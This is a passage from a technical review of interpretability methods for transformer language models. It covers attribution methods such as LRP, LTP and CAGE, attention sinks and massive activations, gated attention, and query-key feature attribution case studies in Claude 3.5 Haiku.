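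LRP's propagation rules are partly conventions. If a network computes x²y as (x·x)·y, splitting every product equally gives x half the relevance, but if it computes x·(x·y), x gets three quarters. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to LRP because two networks with identical outputs can get different maps, which never happens with gradients. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds that earlier versions for transformers ignored the encoding of token positions and therefore did not conserve relevance.

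### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, turn the calculation around. A token's logit is the dot product of the model's last vector with a fixed vector for that token, the target. Their method (LTP) carries the target back through the layers until every input position has its own version, tᵢ, and scores the token there as

sᵢ = xᵢ · tᵢ

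At each layer, the new target is the old one plus what is propagated back through the layer's heads and feed-forward block. In the heads, LTP gives a weight of one half to the path through the values and one quarter each to the paths through the queries and keys. In the feed-forward block, it gives equal weight to the path that carries content and the gate that controls it. Jantsch and colleagues chose these weights partly from experiments on Known 1000, a set of factual statements they also use in their main comparison.

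The *disruption* test replaces the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and records the probability of the correct next token, so a lower result is better. The *recovery* test zeroes all the other tokens instead, so a higher result is better. For each test, the table gives the area under the curve of this probability as the number of selected tokens increases, measured on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. SQuAD contains questions with a supporting paragraph, and IMDb contains film reviews.

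| Method | Known 1000: disruption / recovery | SQuAD: disruption / recovery | IMDb: disruption / recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 14.2 / 22.8 | 50.6 / 52.4 | 84.4 / 85.9 |
| Gradient | 12.1 / 22.9 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 84.5 / 84.6 |
| Gradient × input | 12.6 / 21.3 | 34.1 / 63.2 | 82.7 / 84.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.9 / 24.5 | 17.9 / 79.5 | 81.3 / 92.4 |
| Attention rollout | 13.3 / 15.7 | 40.6 / 69.4 | 85.3 / 92.5 |
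| Mean attention | 6.6 / 25.8 | 17.1 / 89.5 | 79.9 / 91.4 |
| LTP | 5.8 / 33.9 | 17.7 / 92.5 | 69.3 / 99.5 |

LTP's lead is clearest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. On SQuAD it barely improves on the average attention from the last token. The comparison leaves out AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP, so the table can't show whether LTP improves on it. LTP took 129 seconds on SQuAD, while activation patching took 5,371 because it reruns the model for every component tested.

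LTP's scores do not sum closely to the logit. Its error was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input, on a measure where 0 means the scores sum to the logit. Jantsch and colleagues also warn that LTP drops interactions between components and that, because it explains logits, it misses anything that works by suppressing competing answers.

### The case for salience over attention

Bastings and Filippova argued that most people who use attention as an explanation want to know which input tokens mattered most for a prediction. The implied user is a developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a convincing one, and they saw no good reason to choose attention for that purpose. Salience methods (their term for gradient, propagation and removal methods) account for the whole computation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe one point in it, where each token's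 vector may already contain information from other tokens. Researchers also often judged attention by how well it agreed with gradients, when they could have used the gradients themselves. Convenience is a weak reason to prefer attention, because computing a gradient takes one line of code.

This argument about which quantity fits the question is hard to fault, but a method can be designed to measure the right quantity and still estimate it badly. In Jantsch and colleagues' table, mean attention beats integrated gradients on five of the six measures and the plain gradient on all six. This may be partly because, on SQuAD and IMDb, they ranked only tokens inside the paragraph or review, which excludes an attention sink at the start of the prompt. The tests also zero the vectors, so a drop in probability may partly reflect strange input, a problem that Bastings and Filippova themselves raise.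 Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that any gradient map is automatically better than an attention map.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledged that salience has limits, since one number per token does not show how tokens work together. They also thought the role of attention was well worth studying for its own sake.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that scores from any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves around a given input, if the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on the Shapley method, are both complete and linear.

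The reason is visible with a single input. A complete method has to return f(2) − f(0) for an input of 2 and a baseline of 0. All of these functions go from 0 to 1 between those points:

- 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which is flat at x = 2
- x/2, which is rising at x = 2
- a function that climbs to 1.5 at x = 1.5 and then falls with slope −1

Each gets a score of 1, so the score cannot show whether a slightly larger input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. The same is true with more inputs if the class of models is rich enough, since changes in a model's output near the input can be offset by changes elsewhere between the baseline and the input.

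Redundant passages create a similar problem for deletion. Let a and b be 1 if passages A and B are present and 0 if not. The output is min(1, a + b) for a model that needs only one passage, (a + b)/2 for a model that adds up their effects, and ab for a model that needs both. With both passages present, integrated gradients gives each passage ½ in all three cases. Deleting A alone would lower the output by 0 in the first case, ½ in the second and 1 in the third.

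The theorems don't apply to the plain gradient because it is not complete, and for a small enough change it gives the correct answer (0, ½ and −1 for the three functions of x). They also don't apply to linear models, because a linear model's slope is the same everywhere. Someone who can state exactly what they want to know can also run the model repeatedly and check its output, for instance after changing 1931 to 1934 in both passages. The theorems show that complete and linear scores *can* fail this badly, not that they do so on a typical trained model. The paper's experiments used tables and images, so they don't show how often such failures occur in language models.

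### Answers that follow written reasoning

All these scores explain one token at a time, given everything before it. This is a problem when the model writes out its reasoning. Suppose it writes "Passage A says the bridge opened in 1931" and then "So the answer is 1931." The final "1931" can depend mostly on the sentence before it. A map for that token then assigns high scores to the model's own text and very low scores to passage A, where that sentence came from.

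Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, describe the usual practice as scoring each output token, discarding the scores on earlier output, and adding up what remains on the prompt. Their alternative, called CAGE, keeps the discarded scores. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores for each generated token sum to 1. The results form a matrix M, which links every generated token to the prompt and the earlier output. Adding up the products along all paths gives the total influence:

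Y = M + M² + M³ + … = M(I − M)⁻¹

The graph connects pieces of text, unlike other attribution graphs that connect features inside the model.

In the bridge example, suppose the reasoning sentence draws 0.9 of its score from A and 0.1 from B, and the answer draws 0.8 from the reasoning sentence and 0.1 directly from each passage. The usual method gives A and B equal scores of 0.1. CAGE gives A a score of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and B a score of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The breadth falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

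Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five scoring methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. On math problems padded with the sentence "Unrelated sentence.", they measured coverage by counting the necessary sentences whose share of the score was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and 134% at most. The largest gains came from methods that replace sentences and had very low coverage without CAGE. With integrated gradients, the change ranged from a 15% gain to a 6% loss. The measure is based on the assumption that a model should use every necessary sentence about equally, which may not be true.

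The deletion tests are better evidence because they measure what the model does. Walker and Ewetz removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracked the probability of the original output. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in the main results, by an average of 16% on the math problems and 11% on two other datasets, although some differences were tiny.

Walker and Ewetz found that the method worked worse without the rescaling. But rescaling makes the prompt's scores sum to 1 for every generated token, as attention weights do, so the map loses its information about depth. If a model answering the Eiffel Tower question first writes down a year it remembers from training, CAGE still attributes that year entirely to the prompt, even if deleting every passage would leave the answer unchanged.

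## What attention looks like when it is recorded

Mapping attention weights requires software that saves them, and most software does not normally save them for long texts. In most language models, a large share of the saved weight goes to the attention sink.

### Storing the weights

One head's weights for a text of n tokens form a table with n rows and n columns. For a million tokens, the table has 10¹² entries, which take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. The mask that hides later tokens makes almost half of them zero. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, count 16,128 heads in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. At a million tokens, their tables would fill about 32,000 terabytes. Short texts are manageable, since at 1,000 tokens the tables for all 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 need about 2 gigabytes.

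Fast attention code never builds the table. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation from 2022, reads the keys and values in blocks and keeps only running totals for each query. In the three-token head from earlier, the values are 0, 1 and 2, and the exponentials of the scores are 1, 3 and 1. The running total of the exponentials is 1, then 4, then 5. The running total of the exponentials times the values is 0, then 3, then 5. Dividing the second total by the first gives the output of 1. The weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 are the individual exponentials divided by the final total of 5, but the code has already discarded those exponentials when it reaches that total.

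A researcher who wants the attention weights can switch to slower code that builds the whole table, or save the queries and keys and recompute selected rows. For a 100-token answer to a million-token prompt, the answer's rows take up 200 megabytes per head. Those rows are enough to map what the answer attended to directly, but attention rollout also requires the rows of all the other positions in the lower layers. Outsiders studying a closed model can do neither, because its developer does not release the queries, keys or attention weights.

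### Models that lack a full set of weights

In some recent open models, many layers have no attention weights to save. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, an article on the model's release in February 2026, Qwen3.5 has about three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a matrix S of fixed size. *HydraHead* (2026) gives the basic version:

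Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, with output yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

*TokenGate* (2026) states that the Gated DeltaNet layers "have no attention weights", but one can derive something similar. In the basic version of these layers, each token adds the outer product of its key and value to a matrix, and multiplying that matrix by the query gives the output. Expanding this gives yₜ = Σⱼ (qₜ·kⱼ)vⱼ. The implied weight qₜ·kⱼ can be negative, and the weights need not sum to 1.

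In Gated DeltaNet the implied weights are harder to interpret. Before it writes a new value, the layer lets the old contents decay and erases part of what it has stored under the same key:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ

Suppose passages A and B of the bridge example produce the same key of length 1 and the same value, "1931", with α = β = 1. Writing B erases A's entry and replaces it with an identical one. A query that matches the key then has an implied weight of 0 on A and 1 on B. Without B, the weight on A would be 1 and the output would be the same. A passage can therefore have zero weight in such a map even though it states the answer and would have supplied it on its own.

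An attention map of Qwen3.5 thus covers about a quarter of its layers, and these attend to positions whose information the other layers have already mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that removing the linear layers multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by more than 35,000, while removing the full-attention layers multiplied it by about 82. The comparison is not quite fair because there are three times as many linear layers, but a map that leaves them out is hard to justify.

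DeepSeek-V4, another 2026 open model, keeps attention weights but doesn't assign them to single tokens. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of layer that merge neighboring tokens' keys and values into shared entries. Compressed Sparse Attention reads only selected entries, while Heavily Compressed Attention merges far more tokens into each entry and reads them all. *DeepSeek V4*, a separate summary based on the model's configuration file, lists 4 tokens per entry for the largest version's sparse layers, which select 1,024 entries, and 128 tokens per entry for its heavily compressed layers. In a million-token text, a sparse layer would therefore select entries covering about 4,100 tokens, or 0.4% of the text, and a heavily compressed layer would read about 7,800 entries.

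Compressed Sparse Attention also keeps a small window of recent tokens uncompressed. If the four bridge passages came early in a long prompt, outside that window, they could all fit into one compressed entry covering 128 tokens. A heavily compressed layer would have a single attention weight for the answer, its paraphrase and the tomato seedlings. An attention map of this model can at best show which stretch of text a layer attended to.

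### The discovery of the sink

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) wanted to run language models on endless text without storing every key and value. When Llama-2-13B kept only the keys and values of the latest 1,024 tokens of a 65,000-token book, its perplexity was 5,158. When it kept those of the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.4 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 5.60 when the first four tokens were replaced with line breaks, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but it hardly mattered which ones.

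They called these tokens attention sinks and traced them to softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when nothing matches its query. The first tokens can take the surplus weight because nearly every later position can attend to them. This also explains the collapse. If a head gives 0.8 to the sink and 0.2 to all the other tokens together, deleting the sink removes four fifths of the softmax denominator. Every other weight becomes five times as large, so a head that had been adding very little to the output now adds a lot.

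Barbero and colleagues measured how common strong sinks are in Llama 3.1. The share of heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the version with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. In the largest model, those heads alone bring the first token's average weight over all heads to at least 0.62.

### Large activations

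The tokens that act as sinks have unusual vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few values in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median was 0.2. These values appear suddenly in an early layer, on the first token and on the first period or line break, and later layers concentrate their attention on those tokens.

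When Sun and colleagues set four of these numbers to zero in one layer, the model's average accuracy on five test sets fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set the four numbers to their average over other texts, accuracy did not change. So the model depends on the numbers, but they carry no information about the particular text. Each head also gets nearly the same contribution from these tokens at every position, which acts as a constant added to the head's output.

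In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the massive activations to a single input channel of one feed-forward block. If the value in that channel is extreme enough, the block's output contains massive activations.

### The sink as a brake on mixing

Attention averages vectors, and if many layers do this over a long text, the vectors at different positions can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks slow this down. They looked at a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. For that head, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the first token has the smallest, so attending to the first token leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

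To test the idea, they changed one word in a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through Gemma. It spread much further when they removed the special token that normally starts the prompt. But removing that token may also damage the model in other ways, which could explain part of the wider spread. In their own small models, trained with the start token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

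Their training experiments avoid this problem by comparing models of about 120 million parameters, trained on the same number of tokens but with different context lengths. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and much more common at longer ones. That fits the account, since a longer text gives a head more to mix, though it doesn't rule out other effects of length.

### Where the sink comes from

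*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the first position can attend only to itself. Every later position receives an average of several value vectors, which reduces the variance (the average of n independent values has 1/n of the variance of one). The first token's vector therefore keeps an unusually high variance. In Llama-2-7B, this high variance activates a few neurons with very large weights in an early feed-forward block, and those neurons produce the massive activations.

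Two interventions support this explanation. When Li and colleagues stopped the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, that token became a sink too. It also became a sink when they amplified how far its attention output deviated from the average, but not when they only made the output vector longer.

GPT-2, an older model, arrives at the same pattern differently. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, point out that every query in GPT-2 includes a learned constant b. Each query-key score therefore contains a term b·kⱼ, which favors or disfavors token j for all queries alike. The first feed-forward block turns the code for position 1 into massive activations, and the key matrix converts these into a key that matches b. The researchers measured the average weight on position 1 in the middle and late layers:

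| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's identity | 0.561 |
| Set b to zero | 0.251 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Give position 1 the code for position 2 | 0.017 |

Many models with attention sinks have no such constant, and others have no position codes of this kind. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form through different circuits in different models, so a correction that works in one model may fail in another.

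Yang and Song (2026) report in *Before Attention Sinks Form* that, in models where the sink appears at different layers for different prompts, the overall geometry of the token vectors changes about two to three layers beforehand. Editing that geometry weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

### Whether softmax makes the sink necessary

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model needs an attention sink to do one simple task. One token in each sequence is marked as a trigger. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except the first when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position. As the model's error goes to zero, its attention weight on the first token must approach 1 at every non-trigger position.

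This is because a non-trigger position that gave substantial weight to ordinary tokens could output zero only if their value vectors were close to zero. But the trigger position computes its average from the same tokens through the same value matrix, so their value vectors must carry their content. The first token has no content in this task, so its value vector can be zero. In a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink in only one layer and at one position. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that does the task without a sink. It replaces softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to 1.

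The task is artificial, but it resembles what heads like the one for apostrophes do, since they are idle most of the time. The theorem doesn't cover models that have another way to switch a head off.

### Gated attention

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, gave models such a switch. They multiply the output of each head by a gate:

gated headᵢ = headᵢ ⊙ σ(xᵢW)

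Here xᵢ is the vector at the position being updated, W is a learned matrix, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A head with nothing to contribute can have a gate near zero, whatever its attention weights are. In a model with 15 billion parameters, adding the gate reduced the average attention weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gated model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 5.76 instead of 6.03, so a gate seems able to do whatever a sink does for a model at least as well.

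In a second version, which put the gate on the value vectors instead, the largest activation dropped from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues infer that a sink does not require massive activations. The first token's share also fell by more than a third, however, so sinks and massive activations are not independent.

Attention maps of gated models look cleaner, but they no longer show which heads are idle. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the sink identifies an idle head. In a gated model, an idle head may spread its weights over real passages while its gate blocks the output. Suppose one head gives 0.25 to each of the four bridge passages and has a gate of 0.05, and another gives all its weight to A and has a gate of 0.9. If the value vectors have the same length, averaging the raw weights gives a breadth of 2.9, while multiplying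 them by the gates first gives 1.2. This affects current models, since MaxText, a software library for language models, implements Qwen3.5's full-attention layers with gates.

### Correcting a map for the sink

Suppose the averaged weights are 0.6 on the sink and 0.1 on each of the four passages. The sink's term in the entropy, −0.6 ln 0.6, is 0.306, and the other four are 0.230 each. They add up to 1.227, so the breadth is about 3.4 out of 5 items. Without the sink, the shares rescale to 0.25 each and the breadth is 4 out of 4. In general, if the sink has a share s and the other items have a breadth of b among themselves, the uncorrected breadth is

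b^(1−s) × exp(−s ln s − (1−s) ln(1−s))

With a sink of 0.8, the same four equal passages give only 2.2. Sinks are stronger in larger Llama 3.1 models, so an uncorrected comparison could make those models appear to draw on fewer passages even if the relative weights on the passages were identical.

Dropping the sink is justified if the question is which content the model used. In Xiao and colleagues' line-break experiment, the content was different and the predictions barely changed, which is close to the second counterfactual in the definition of use. The sink's share is still worth reporting, because it gives a rough idea of how idle the heads were. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the average weight on the first token and the average total on all other tokens separately.

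The result also depends on whether the sink is dropped before or after averaging the heads. Suppose one head gives 0.2 to the sink and 0.8 to passage A, and a second gives 0.99 to the sink and 0.01 to D. Dropping the sink and rescaling each head before averaging gives A and D equal shares and a breadth of 2, because the second head counts as much as the first even though almost all its attention went to the sink. Averaging first and then dropping the sink gives A 98.8% and a breadth of 1.07. Weighting by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues do, also helps, because it shrinks the sink's share without anyone having to decide which tokens are sinks.

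That decision is not always easy. In Llama-2-7B, the first period in the text is also a sink, and in the bridge prompt it may well be the one at the end of passage A. A map that adds up weights by passage would then count that attention toward A, even though it has nothing to do with the bridge. Sun and colleagues also found large activations on words such as "and" and "of" in Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B. A map could also leave out relevant attention if the model has no special start token, because the first token may then be a real word whose content matters.

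GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, complicates the correction further. Fu and colleagues explain that it adds learned terms to the softmax denominator, which act as virtual sink tokens. The weights on the real tokens therefore sum to less than 1, and software that rescales them to 1 erases the information about idle heads. Yang and Song still found a sink on the first real token in this model, so the usual correction remains necessary.

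### Reading a recorded pattern

A recording can show where a head read from and under what conditions. Ran-Milo describes a head in Llama 2-7B, first documented by Guo and colleagues in 2024, that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. Together with a small value vector at the first token, this pattern is good evidence that the head contributes little when the model processes Wikipedia text. If a sparse layer does not select an entry, the entry's attention weight is exactly zero and the layer's attention cannot have read it directly at that step, although the same information may have reached the layer through another position.

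The recording doesn't show whether the head's activity on code affects what the model writes, or why a token receives a large weight. The reason could be the token's meaning or its position, and attention also tends to fall with distance. The recorded weights in Llama 2 would have looked much the same if the first words of a text had mattered for their meaning. Xiao and colleagues had to replace the words and run the model again to rule that out.

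## Case studies of single heads and single answers

Researchers at Anthropic can sometimes explain why a head attended to a token by splitting the query-key score behind the attention weight into parts that people can name. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this method to a handful of prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024.

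### Splitting an attention score

Features are directions in the residual stream. One feature might be active on the names of aunts and uncles, another on correct answers. Researchers find features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each vector as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary, a constant, and a leftover error. They label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

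An attention score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the vector at the query position and also in the vector at the key position. If both vectors are sums of features, the score multiplies out into one term for each pair:

score = Σₘ Σₙ zₘ z′ₙ sₘₙ + terms with the constants and errors

Here zₘ is the activation of feature m at the query position, and z′ₙ is the activation of feature n at the key position. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) defines sₘₙ as the dot product of feature m's query vector and feature n's key vector, divided by √d. Apart from positional effects, sₘₙ depends only on the model's weights, so it is the same in every text. If 100 features are active at each position, a single score has 10,000 of these terms, and the analyst reads only the largest.

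Suppose a head at the end of the bridge question scores the years in passages A and C like this:

| Query feature | Key feature | "1931" in A | "1928" in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a year comes next" | "year" | 3 | 3 |
| "about an opening" | "date of an opening" | 1 | 0 |
| Total score | | 4 | 3 |

If these were the only two tokens the head could attend to, softmax would give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The "year" pair has the largest term but doesn't affect this split, since subtracting 3 from both scores leaves the weights unchanged. It only raises the weights of the two years relative to other words. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the score at each position, while the weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions. They had to search for important competing positions by hand.

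### Completing attribution graphs

They developed the method to address a limitation of attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) had introduced four months earlier. An attribution graph shows how a model produced one token. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the errors, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To keep these effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention weights at their recorded values. The graph could therefore show what a head had copied, but not why the head had attended to the token it copied from.

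In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence in the attribution graph. They suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out. A low score in such a graph is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use a token.

To add the missing part, Kamath and colleagues first calculate how much each head h contributes to an edge from a source feature s to a target feature t:

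loadingₕ = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀ Oₕ Vₕ vₛ) × (attention weight of head h)

The a's are the activations of the two features, the v's are their directions, and Vₕ and Oₕ are the head's value and output matrices. The analyst picks the heads with the largest loadings and splits their scores into feature pairs.

Tracing which heads carry an edge is only practical if the edge crosses a single layer. Across five layers with 16 heads each, information could take 17⁵ routes, or about 1.4 million, if it passes through one head or none in each layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. But effects through the feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the exact prompt they studied.

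### Aunt Sally

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Researchers call this induction, where a model that has read A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. The original attribution graph had a strong edge from the word "Sally" to the output "Sally", which doesn't explain why the model copied that word rather than another.

Kamath and colleagues used query-key attribution to show that the model copies the name in two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads attend back to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature on the query side matches a "title before a name" feature on the key side. These heads copy information to the "Sally" position that marks it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", the queries of other heads match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular, so these heads attend to "Sally" and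 copy the name.

To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they entered the query-key part of the relevant heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. Because the edit left the name itself available to copy, this is good evidence that the features affect the answer by directing attention.

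They had to edit roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits. They think later heads compensate, so if one head stops attending to "Sally", another that had not been attending to the word starts to. Redundant heads can thus hide each other's importance, much as passages A and B do in the bridge example, and a recorded map doesn't show which heads would compensate in this way.

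An attention weight can also have several causes. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the heads that find "Sue" match "Mary" with "token after Mary". They also independently match the aunt-or-uncle features at both tokens. Someone who removed just one of these matches might see little change in the weight and wrongly conclude that the match didn't matter.

### Multiple choice and yes-or-no questions

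In another prompt, the user asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The heads that carry this answer match a feature for needing a multiple-choice answer to "correct answer" features on option B. The constant on the query side also favors "correct answer" features, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in other contexts too. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on B and added them to A or C, the model's choice shifted as they expected.

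The model needs knowledge stored in its weights to recognize 1945 as correct, because nothing in the prompt identifies it as the year the war ended. These heads then pick up the matching letter. An attention map of them would highlight option B, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had found the answer in the text. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the "correct answer" features arose, because error nodes obscured much of the features' input.

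They also asked Haiku the yes-or-no question of whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the stated color to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side, attention to "banana" shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the right color and then compares it with the stated one. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

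Averaging over heads could erase this difference. Suppose that when the color is yellow, the heads for a fit give "banana" a weight of 0.6 and the heads for a clash give it 0.1, and that these weights are reversed when the color is red. The average is 0.35 in both cases, although the answers are opposite.

### Heads with several jobs

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) starts from single heads instead of single answers. It presents a tool that collects texts in which a given head attends strongly and lets the user inspect the feature pairs behind each weight. According to its documentation, Anthropic's released code, *headvis*, ignores the first token when it looks for the largest weights, which keeps the usual attention sink out of the ranking.

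One early head in Haiku was already known to attend from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Luger and colleagues found that it also attends within years, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776, which is split into two tokens, and within long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each of the three behaviors, so they seem to be unrelated. Someone who had studied the head only on line breaks would misinterpret most of what it does with years and long words.

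Even this description was incomplete. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed that cutoff.

The researchers also examined one of the heads that select multiple-choice answers. None of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. In prompts about sentiment labels and in dialogues, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. Different features are active in each task, but the head's key matrix maps many of them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function. They are not fully convinced, since they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

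### The foreign city and the word "a"

Another head in the study responds mostly to places. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all of them are in one country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The head's query and key matrices explain the result. After subtracting averages, a country's query vector points away from the key vectors of its own cities, with a mean cosine of −0.47, and is unrelated to those of other cities (0.01). In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities point in slightly similar directions (0.17), so the head reverses the relationship. A strong weight between two words in this head often means that they don't belong together, which is the opposite of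 how people tend to read attention weights.

The head was harder to interpret on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The strongest feature pair matched an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features into the position of "a". The weight on "a" fell to 0.08 when Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, and to 0.10 when they replaced it with Lusaka, the Zambian capital.

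The drop from 0.87 to 0.08 with Zambia is less striking given that the median weight for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Most of the drop therefore occurs with a typical replacement, and the part specific to Zambia is closer to the difference between 0.27 and 0.08. The evidence for the earlier head's role is that its output contains the features that the later head matches. Deleting "chikumbuso" would test that link more directly.

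The token a head attends to may not be where the information came from. A map of this head highlights "a", which a reader would probably dismiss as noise or an attention sink. Filtering out short, common words would make the map look cleaner but remove the only trace of "chikumbuso". Such cases can occur in any layer after the first, because earlier layers mix information between tokens.

Even when the head attends to the right position, it may do so because of one feature and copy another. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes this point about features in general. In the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads attend to a position partly because it is marked as an aunt's name, and they copy "Sally" from it.

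### The search for better units

If one head can do three unrelated jobs, a map with one panel per head divides the computation in the wrong places. Luger and colleagues would like to replace heads with units that each do one job, as sparse features have partly done for feed-forward blocks. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can tell its jobs apart without help from other heads, whereas a feed-forward neuron writes in only one direction and its meanings can be told apart only with the help of other neurons. Splitting such a head might therefore be fairly easy, but nobody has yet shown that a set of single-job heads can reproduce the original.

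The reverse problem is attention superposition, in which one job is spread over several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, an April 2025 update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained 100,000 features to imitate attention in an 18-layer model. When they tied each feature to a single head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error. In another experiment, an autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained on one layer each, which suggests that jobs are spread over layers too.

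A year later, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed example, in a real language model, of a job that can be understood only by looking at several heads together. The two findings are compatible, because tying features to single heads would also hurt if several heads did the same understandable job in parallel.

Some heads' jobs may be hard to describe even with the right units. A head's score can combine as many independent matches as its key vectors have dimensions. Luger and colleagues think a job with two to six matches would be manageable, but they don't know whether some jobs need close to the maximum. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each make only one match, and they could not get close with a reasonable number of features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026)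 instead looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys align, and reports that people can interpret them.

Positions compete for a head's attention, so a head can follow the rule "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. Studying one pair of tokens at a time, as Luger and colleagues did, cannot reveal that rule.

Several existing methods already break attention layers into smaller units:

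| Method | What it learns | Where the attention patterns come from |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output autoencoder | Features in a layer's combined attention output | The original heads |
| Multi-token transcoder | Features that heads carry between positions | Learned mixtures of the original heads' patterns |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | New heads that imitate the layer | New query-key matrices |

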